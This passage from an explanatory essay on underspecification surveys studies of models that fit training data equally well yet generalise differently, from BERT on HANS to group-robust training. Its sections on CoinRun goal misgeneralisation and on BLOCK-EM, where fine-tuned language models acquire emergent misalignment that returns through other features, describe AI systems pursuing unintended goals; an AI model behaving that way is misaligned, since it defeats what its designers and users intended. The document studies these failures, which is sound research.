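The spread on pixelated pictures is more than twenty times the spread on ordinary ones, and far too large to be luck. If the networks were equally good and their mistakes on different pictures were independent, the spread across 50,000 test pictures would be at most 0.18 points. A developer could not have picked the better networks in advance, because accuracy on the ordinary test showed no clear correlation with accuracy on the damaged pictures.

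The differences between runs suggest that the networks rely on somewhat different features of ordinary photographs, though they do not show which ones. The low average is less informative and does not prove that the networks had learned a spurious pattern, because pixelation removes detail that any model might need.

A theoretical result in the same paper shows how such differences can stay hidden. If two very large networks have different random weights in the first layer, and only the second layer is trained, their held-out error is practically the same. Yet for either network, adding a certain small shift to every input roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other network's.

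### Cameras, occupations and genes

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies' scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Scores vary more on small samples, and the new camera supplied only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference remained significant after correcting for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability for the new one.

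The evidence from ten skin-condition classifiers is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time.

For language, the researchers trained BERT, a model that learns from large amounts of text, five times from scratch with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times for each of two tasks. In the first, the model rated how similar two sentences are. The stress test checked whether the model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many occupations. A model that ignored gender would rate both pairs the same.

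The correlation between these differences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, although all the runs did about equally well on the task itself. In the second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 while accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. More accurate models relied on gender hardly any more than less accurate ones, so accuracy on these tasks does not require it. Models that shared a first training stage also tended to resemble one another, especially on the pronoun task, so the seed used in that stage has a lasting effect.

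Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. Genetic risk scores are weighted sums of genetic variants, and many variants are so closely correlated that developers keep only one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British people, who made up most of the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people the researchers classed as non-British. A score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). The standard method of choosing variants was slightly better than a random choice for the British group and no better for the other. A variant that affects eye pressure presumably does so in both groups, but variants correlated with it in one population may not be correlated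 with it in another.

### A hundred runs on the same sentences

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports larger differences between runs than any of these tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs used to train models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer changed.

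Word overlap is a spurious pattern in such data. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second often follows from the first. The stress test, called HANS, includes pairs for which relying on overlap gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Guessing would score 50 percent on HANS.

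| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI, held-out | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| HANS, misleading phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentences ("The student was stopped by the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The 100 runs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary test. All of them answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and another 526 incorrectly. But on the swapped sentences, one run apparently followed word overlap every time, while another got about two thirds right.

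*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who examined the final weights of these 100 models. The models that did better on the overlap examples and those that failed on them lay in separate regions. Moving from one model's weights to another's within a region does not require passing through weights with a high error, but moving between regions does. So the two groups seem to have found different solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

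D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five versions of a larger BERT. Accuracy on the held-out test stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 percent, but results on HANS again varied widely, and the seed of the first training stage also mattered. Held-out accuracy barely predicted the HANS score (a rank correlation of 0.07). It predicted somewhat better how well a model handled spelling mistakes (a correlation of about 0.4).

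Chance does not always have this much influence. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two of them trained six types of network, 100 times each, on artificial sentences that fitted two different grammatical rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others had a strong bias towards one rule in some runs and towards the other rule in others.

### Is the difference only noise?

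Two runs can also get different scores because one was lucky with the test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. Their test accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

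The size of this luck is easy to work out. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify picture i. If mistakes on different pictures are independent, the variance of the accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for Jordan's networks, and the actual figure was 0.149 points. The small excess corresponds to a real standard deviation of only about 0.033 points.

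This result fits with underspecification, which requires the models to be equally good on data from the training source. But it undermines claims that rest on small differences or small test sets. Jordan applied the same correction to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The seed therefore has a much larger real effect after a distribution shift, though here it is still only about a quarter of a point.

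Networks with equal accuracy also make different mistakes. Of Jordan's runs, 36.2 percent classified one CIFAR-10 test picture correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single binary digit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement between networks as changing the seed. Jordan confirmed this but found that the effect depends on how long training lasts.

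The design, training data and first training stage that runs share often explain more of a failure than the seed does. All 50 ResNet-50 networks did badly on pixelated pictures, with an average loss of 56 points and a spread of 2.4. In the BERT experiment, all 100 runs failed on passive sentences, and results were fairly similar across runs in five of the six main categories of HANS. In the sixth, which contains the misleading word-overlap pairs, the runs averaged only 28 percent. The best run scored 55 percent, so a developer who retrained BERT until a good run turned up would still get a model that often makes the word-overlap mistake.

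These networks are also small and old by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. BiT, a larger-scale model, was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test. Its runs varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures, but more than twice as much when the contrast changed.

### Good models that training does not find

Repeated runs show only the models that a particular method tends to return. Many other models may fit the data about as well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, a statistician who wants to predict something from five of 30 available measurements has about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Usually many of these choices give an error within 1 percent of the lowest, and each suggests that a different set of measurements matters. Breiman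 also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Two models can rely on different patterns and still make the same prediction for everyone. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where the predictions differ too. To measure it, the paper compares a baseline model with every model of the same type whose training error is at most slightly higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of these models. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if a single one of these models replaced the baseline.

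The smallest example has 100 people and two yes/no facts about each, with 25 people for every combination of answers. The correct prediction is "yes" when exactly one fact is true. No weighted sum with a cut-off can get all four groups right, but four different ones get three groups right, each failing on a different group.

| First fact | Second fact | Correct | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
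| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

All four models are 75 percent accurate. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 of the 100 people, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. The prediction for every person depends on which model is chosen, so the ambiguity is 100 percent.

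The discrepancy between two models cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because when they give different yes/no answers, one must be wrong. In the example, the discrepancy equals this limit, 25 + 25 = 50 percent. Two models that make no errors on the training data therefore never disagree on it. A model that uses body shape and one that uses the date stamp both fit all the correctly labelled photographs, so they show no predictive multiplicity on them, but they can disagree about every photograph from a different camera.

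Marx and colleagues applied the measures to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about over 17 percent of people, and the predictions for 44 percent of people depended on which model was chosen. Their method searches for the models that conflict most, so the models a developer would typically get would disagree about fewer people.

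*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less conflict in another tool for predicting reoffending, which has been in use for over 15 years. It reports that models with similar accuracy but different weights can agree on individuals far more often than the worst-case theory guarantees. For the remaining disagreements, it proposes giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns.

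### Forcing models to use different features

A search for conflicting models can also target data from outside the training source. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define the degree of underspecification as

volume of H′ / volume of H,

where H is the set of all models that a given design can express. H′ is the largest group of them that satisfies three conditions. Each model has a low error on the training data, each has a low error on held-out data, and any two give different answers on nearly all examples from outside the training source.

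The third condition is too strict if taken literally. With yes/no answers, at least two of any three models must agree on each example, so H′ could contain at most two models, and a set of two models has no volume. The definition is more useful as an idea than as a formula, and the method Teney and colleagues derive from it uses a weaker condition.

They train several models side by side and penalise each pair for relying on the same features. A model's input gradient, ∇f(x), lists how much its score changes when each pixel of picture x changes. The penalty for a pair is

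cos²(angle between ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x)).

The penalty is zero if one model responds only to the animal's outline and another only to the corner with the stamp, because their gradients are at right angles. It is 1 if both respond to the same pixels in the same proportions.

Models can satisfy this penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels, so a second penalty discourages them from responding to changes that do not occur in natural pictures. The researchers use unlabelled pictures to estimate which changes do occur. Ideally, these pictures should include the kind the system will be used on.

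The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each of the four pictures predicted the label perfectly. In each test set, only one of them was still informative. The table gives the accuracy of the best of eight models on each test set.

| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Both penalties, then fine-tuning | Training with only this picture informative |
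| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With ordinary training, the models relied on the digit alone, and changing the starting weights made no useful difference. Training with the penalties showed that the same type of network could learn at least three other patterns from the same collages. Someone who had compared only the ordinary runs could have wrongly concluded that the data determined the answer. With only the first penalty, even 1,024 models averaged 71.9 percent across the four tests, compared with 84.8 percent for the eight models in the table.

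Teney and colleagues also used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals for training networks to detect tumours. Earlier researchers had trained a network on it from scratch ten times, and accuracy at new hospitals varied widely with the seed. Teney and colleagues took one of these networks and retrained only its last layer. Ordinary retraining gave 68.4 percent accuracy at the test hospitals, with almost no difference between seeds. When they trained 12 last layers with the penalties and combined the best ones, accuracy rose to 82.5 percent. The network had therefore learned features that work at other hospitals, but ordinary training of the last layer made little use of them.

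The researchers got the 82.5 percent by using labelled images from the new hospitals to choose which models to keep. Accuracy at the training hospitals would not have identified those models, because it did not correlate with accuracy at the new ones.

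## What can single out the intended pattern?

When two patterns agree on every training example, only information from outside those examples can single out the intended one. For the tumour detectors, that information came from labelled images from new hospitals. Bell and Wang describe a similar limit on finding causes. A scientist can change one thing and see whether another changes too, but a system learning from a fixed training set cannot.

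The added information may be examples for which the patterns lead to different predictions, a record of where each example came from, or a list of the groups that matter. People can also use what they know to remove examples from the data or block features inside the model.

### Examples on which the patterns disagree

Suppose 950 of the team's 1,000 photographs have the usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and the other 50 have the opposite one. A model that uses only background gets those 50 labels wrong. But a high-capacity model can use background and memorise the 50 exceptions, which fits all 1,000 labels as well as using body shape does. The 50 photographs therefore help only if memorising them is harder for the model than learning shape.

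For a weighted sum trained by gradient descent, the relevant cost is the sum of squared weights. Let body shape be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the background be +3 for grass and −3 for sand. Each photograph also has a private feature of size 17, as in the earlier example of memorised exceptions. Using shape alone costs 1. Using the background and memorising k exceptions costs

1/9 + k · (2/17)²,

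because the background gives each exception a margin of −1, and its private feature has to raise that to +1. With 50 exceptions the cost is 0.80, so memorising is cheaper. With 100 it is 1.50, so shape is cheaper.

The max-margin solution combines all these features. The table shows what shape and background contribute to it, and the resulting margin for a new photograph with a misleading background.

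| Exceptions among 1,000 | Shape | Background | Margin, new photograph with misleading background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.765 | −0.572 |
| 50 | 0.427 | 0.500 | −0.073 |
| 60 | 0.464 | 0.457 | +0.006 |
| 100 | 0.568 | 0.335 | +0.233 |

The model follows the background when there are up to 59 exceptions, and body shape when there are 60 or more. If the private features had size 10 instead of 17, memorising would take larger weights, and 22 exceptions would be enough to make the model follow body shape.

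A preference for short descriptions gives a similar result. Suppose, using the same guesses as for the date stamp, that the background rule takes 500 bits and the shape rule takes 20,000. Listing 50 exceptions among 1,000 photographs takes about 282 bits, so the background rule with its list is much shorter than the shape rule. With 5,000 exceptions among 100,000 photographs, the list takes about 28,600 bits, and the shape rule is shorter. So more data of the same kind can help if the patterns disagree in a fixed share of the photographs.

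*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) identifies a geometric and a statistical imbalance that make gradient descent rely on a spurious pattern. The calculation above is an example of the geometric one. The paper also shows that, on the easy tasks it studies, linear models do not fail once both imbalances are gone. To get such data, someone has to suspect that background and shape don't always occur together, and then photograph cows on beaches.

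*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether such examples also protect against shortcuts they don't cover. It fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on examples with known types of spurious pattern, and tested them on other types. The models did better on unseen types when the training set contained more types, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. The paper suggests that the models may have been relying on shortcuts to do well on ordinary pictures. Another possibility is that models trained mostly on misleading pictures become too ready to reject the obvious answer.

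### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward was what the designers intended, but an agent could earn it equally well by learning to go to the coin or learning to go right.

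When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. According to the paper, the difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

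Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2 percent of them, about 2,000 levels, greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and a larger share helped more. At 2 percent, an agent that ignores the coin loses less than 1 percent of its possible reward if it still hits more than half of the moved coins. This small loss was enough to change what the agent learned, presumably because heading for a visible coin is easier than memorising where 2,000 coins are.

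The moved coins do not have to cover every position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in it. But a small change is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

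The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent was at the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept going through it in all 114 trials. The two components had learned different spurious patterns from the same levels.

In another maze, the reward during training was always a yellow line. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and only they could say which, because the training mazes were consistent with both.

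### Data from several environments

A team may know where each photograph came from without knowing which patterns are spurious. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses information about these sources, which researchers call environments. The method is based on the idea that the true signal should predict the label in the same way in every environment, while the reliability of a spurious pattern is likely to vary.

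Suppose body shape matches 75 percent of the labels in each of two equally large collections, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. Background matches 90 percent in one collection and 80 percent in the other. Ordinary training pools the photographs, so background matches 85 percent and looks better than shape. But a model that uses only background should be 90 percent confident in the first collection and 80 percent in the second, so no single setting is best in both. A model that uses only shape should be 75 percent confident in both. The method therefore looks for features Φ and a final classifier w that minimise

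Σ Lₑ(w ∘ Φ), summed over environments e,

on condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment separately.

Comparing environments can single out the true signal only if that signal matches the labels equally well in every environment and the spurious pattern does not. A date stamp that appears on every farm's cow pictures violates this condition, because it is spurious but matches the labels equally well on every farm. Body shape, the true signal, also violates it if one collection has more labelling mistakes than the other, because shape then matches the labels less often there.

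The method can also fail when there are few environments. Suppose a score for grass averages +3 for cows and −3 for camels in one collection, and a score for fences averages +1 and −1. In a second collection, the two scores swap averages. Each score's averages differ between the collections, but the sum of the scores averages +4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. If the sum's random variation is also the same in both, the method treats the sum as invariant. A classifier that relied on it would fail in a third collection with cows on bare ground and camels in a grassy, fenced zoo. Finding such a weighted sum means solving one equation per environment, with one unknown weight per spurious feature. A solution usually exists unless there are more environments than spurious features.

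The choice of environments therefore matters a great deal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used coloured digits in three environments, where the link between colour and label was +90, +80 or −90 percent (the minus sign means the link was reversed). Standard methods did well in the first two environments and badly in the third. Adding an environment with a +70 percent link still left the worst result far from the typical one, but adding one with a −80 percent link brought the two much closer. The −80 percent environment helped because colour already pointed to the wrong label in it, like the moved coins in CoinRun.

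*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that features made invariant across the training environments may not be invariant elsewhere. Other methods use unlabelled pictures from the place where the network will be used, and train the network to produce similar features for these and the training pictures. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) finds that some methods that use such unlabelled pictures do worse than ordinary training when spurious patterns are present and there are few new pictures. According to the paper, the feature-matching methods do worse because they often match the backgrounds instead of the objects.

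*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several environments. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best results on all seven. The paper argues that a method for new environments is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing among the models it produces. A developer who chooses by the score in the new environment uses information that would not be available in practice. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) adds that pretrained weights can carry information about the test data. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to their algorithms may have come from such information.

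### Knowing which groups matter

Waterbirds, the collection of images of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds, has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. A network that relies on the background can have high average accuracy and still do badly on water birds shown against land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

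If someone has recorded each training picture's group, a developer can minimise the worst group's error instead of the average error. Sagawa and colleagues introduced this approach, called group distributionally robust optimisation, in 2020. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) found that a much smaller change can be enough. They train a network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on data with equal numbers from every group. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the rest of the network. In the balanced data, the background matches the label only half the time, so retraining lowers its weight and raises the weight of features of the bird.

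A third method, Just Train Twice, trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) lists results for all three methods on Waterbirds and on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, where words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
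| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Minimising the worst group's error | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Retraining the last layer | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |

On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points, so the network must already have learned useful features of the birds but given them too little weight. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le et al., 2025) supports this view, reporting that a fully trained network contains a smaller one that uses only the intended features. On MultiNLI, retraining gained less than half as much as minimising the worst group's error, so the last layer was probably not the whole problem there. Retraining it would not help a network that had never learned the true signal, such as those that ignored every complex feature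 when a simple one was available.

Minimising the worst group's error and balancing the groups both require someone to decide that background matters and label each picture's background. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, note that such group labels are typically unknown. Just Train Twice infers the groups from a network's mistakes, which assumes that the pattern a network learns most easily is the spurious one. If the easy pattern is body shape, the first network's mistakes will include the brown cows the labeller marked as camels. Giving those pictures more weight would teach the second network the labeller's mistake.

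### Removing examples

Developers can also try to remove the examples from which a network learns a shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim found that only a few examples may be responsible. They drew a line through 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures from one category, 0.2 percent of the training set, and then added the line to test pictures from another category. The network misclassified almost none of these test pictures when the 100 training pictures showed objects that are easy for a network to learn, but almost all of them when the training pictures were the hardest to learn.

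A likely reason is that the network soon has little error left to correct on easy pictures, while its error on hard pictures remains and using the line is a simple way to remove it. This explanation fits the course of training, since with the easy pictures the network relied on the line at first but later stopped.

The researchers then trained a network to tell men from women in photographs where some of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the photographs of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97 percent of the easiest ones made no difference. Removing the hardest photographs in each category also worked, and a developer can do this without knowing who wears glasses.

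The same step would do harm in the example with 950 usual backgrounds. When a spurious pattern is that common, the hardest photographs are mostly those that contradict it, so the team would delete the cows on sand. For such data, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and remove the hardest pictures only from the groups with the usual background. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9 percent on Waterbirds and 75.9 percent on MultiNLI. They say their method needs no information about the spurious pattern when the pattern is weak, but a developer still has to know whether it is weak. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing pruning methods, which aim to save computing time, can produce highly biased classifiers.

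Developers also have to remove the examples before training. Yang and colleagues tried to undo a rare spurious pattern by continuing to train a network without the examples that contained it. After 70 more passes through the data, as many as in the original training, the network relied on the pattern about as much as before. Once the network has learned the pattern, the remaining examples provide little training signal for unlearning it.

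### Blocking features inside the model

A developer can instead leave the data unchanged and restrict which internal features training may strengthen. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies this to emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task learns the task but also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The training examples fit both a change limited to the task and a much broader one. The researchers identified a small set of internal features that controlled the bad behaviour and penalised the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning.

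Across six kinds of fine-tuning data, this method reduced the bad behaviour by up to 95 percent without making the model worse at the intended task. But the behaviour returned when fine-tuning went on for long enough, and the paper reports evidence that the model had begun to use other features or layers. Blocking certain features does not remove the reason training favours the pattern. People must also have seen the behaviour and recognised it as unwanted to know which features to block.

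### Does held-out accuracy predict accuracy after a shift?

The extra work these remedies take would be unnecessary if the model with the best held-out score were also the best on data from elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) presents the strongest evidence that this is often the case. The researchers tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large networks, on data from the training source and on data from elsewhere. They rescaled each accuracy with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which spreads out values near 0 and 100 percent. Plotted against each other, the two rescaled accuracies lay close to a straight line.

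R² measures the share of the variation in models' accuracy on shifted data that their accuracy on the original data accounts for. It was 0.996 for 219 models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.881 for pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. All the models lost accuracy on the new version of ImageNet, but those that were more accurate on the original version were also more accurate on the new one.

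Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which each category is a round cloud of points. The shift changes the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier,

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(held-out accuracy),

with an error that shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95 percent held-out accuracy gets about 87.5 percent after the shift, and one with 99 percent gets about 94.8 percent. The proof requires that the direction of the shift be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. That is plausible for a change of weather, but not for a new camera without date stamps if the classifiers have learned to rely on the stamp.

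Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95 percent held-out accuracy scored from about 50 to 95 percent at a new hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that on the same collection, a higher held-out score can accompany a lower score after the shift. They took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained each one's last layer 100 times, varying the seed and the number of passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The trend became obvious when they added models deliberately trained to differ. They found similar conflicts, to varying degrees, in four of five other collections, including Waterbirds.

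They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The plot showed only a vertical band of models with the same held-out accuracy but very different scores at the new hospital.

The two sets of results are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and a model that recognises objects better usually does so everywhere. Teney and colleagues compared models that were already good, and such models can make their last gains in held-out accuracy by relying more on a spurious pattern. A held-out score is therefore useful for rejecting poor models but less reliable for choosing among good ones. It is least reliable when the shift reverses a pattern that the models use.

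Unlabelled data do not solve this problem. Without spurious patterns, the rate at which two networks agree follows the same line as their accuracy, so a developer can estimate accuracy in a new setting without labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that spurious patterns bend both lines into moon shapes, with the agreement curve above the accuracy curve. Networks that share a shortcut give the same wrong answers, so the estimate is too high.

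Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the tests are at fault for the straight lines, which seem to suggest that shifts rarely reverse a pattern in practice. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a spurious pattern, and show that the straight line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test collections they examined still show the line, so a model can do well on them while relying on spurious patterns. This may also be why ordinary training did so well in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. The collections examined came partly from the same test suite, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

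Averages can also hide failures within a single collection. Suppose replacing an old model with a new one raises accuracy from 60 to 85 percent on 70 percent of the shifted pictures but lowers it from 70 to 50 percent on the other 30 percent. Average accuracy rises from 63 to 74.5 percent, which hides the drop. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard collections for such failures in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They found subsets, occasionally more than half of the shifted test set, in which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse.

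A search through enough subsets will find some of this kind by chance. The researchers report that the pictures in their subsets share recognisable content. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it does not show how often a user would meet such pictures. Salaudeen and Chiou's team recommends looking for better tests in natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the circumstances in which people collect data. Someone still has to judge which patterns the event disturbed and whether the true signal stayed the same.

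## Do large pretrained models choose by understanding?

The cow and camel classifier starts from random weights and learns only from its 1,000 photographs. Many developers now start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from an enormous collection of text or pictures. They fine-tune it or put a few labelled examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. A large language model can describe a cow and explain why a camera prints a date. If such a model relies on body shape and ignores the date stamp, it may do so because of that knowledge. The last step of the argument, that something other than an understanding of cows picks out the pattern, might then be false for that model.

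### What pretraining adds

A model with two weights shows how earlier training can settle the choice. Let body shape, x₁, and the date stamp, x₂, both be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel in every training photograph, and let the score be

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. A photograph of a cow from a camera that prints no stamp has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so its score is w₁ − w₂. Training doesn't change that score, however many photographs the team uses.

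If both weights start at zero, the model has no answer for this cow. If pretraining has left w₁ at 0.8 and w₂ at 0, the score is 0.8 and the model answers "cow". If those two values are swapped, it answers "camel". In a real network, features share weights and differ in size, so training on the photographs can change the balance between features, but the starting weights still affect the answer.

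In Bayesian terms, pretraining sets the starting odds between two patterns, and new examples that fit both leave those odds unchanged. Pretraining can therefore make a model prefer one pattern even though the new examples favour neither.

A pretrained model's preference for one pattern over another still comes from data, though that data is older and far more varied. A model trained on text about cows on beaches and about camera settings has been exposed to cases in which the animal's shape, the ground and the camera stamps appear separately. If two patterns also occur together in the pretraining data, the model again cannot distinguish the true signal from the coincidental one by data alone.

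### Examples that fit two rules

In-context learning means placing labelled examples in a model's prompt without changing its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, prompts with 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They then tested the model on texts for which the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

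With only sixteen labels, many unrelated features can match them all by luck, but GPT-3 strongly favored sentiment over topic, length and final punctuation. People sort reviews by sentiment much more often than by punctuation, and a model trained on their writing could plausibly have learned to do the same, though Si and colleagues reach no conclusion about how the preference arises.

The preference did not always match the task people had in mind. On MultiNLI sentence pairs, the original GPT-3 could go by whether one sentence implied the other or by whether the text came from a government document or a work of fiction. It went by the source of the text 88 percent of the time. When the alternative was word overlap, the spurious pattern BERT had relied on, it went by overlap 70 percent of the time. A later version, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, favored the intended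 rule in both cases, though that extra training may have included similar tasks.

Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the alternative rule. The table shows how often each model followed that rule, averaged over all tasks and features.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| A plain instruction to use the alternative rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
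| Labels that describe the rule, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half of the examples contradict the usual rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

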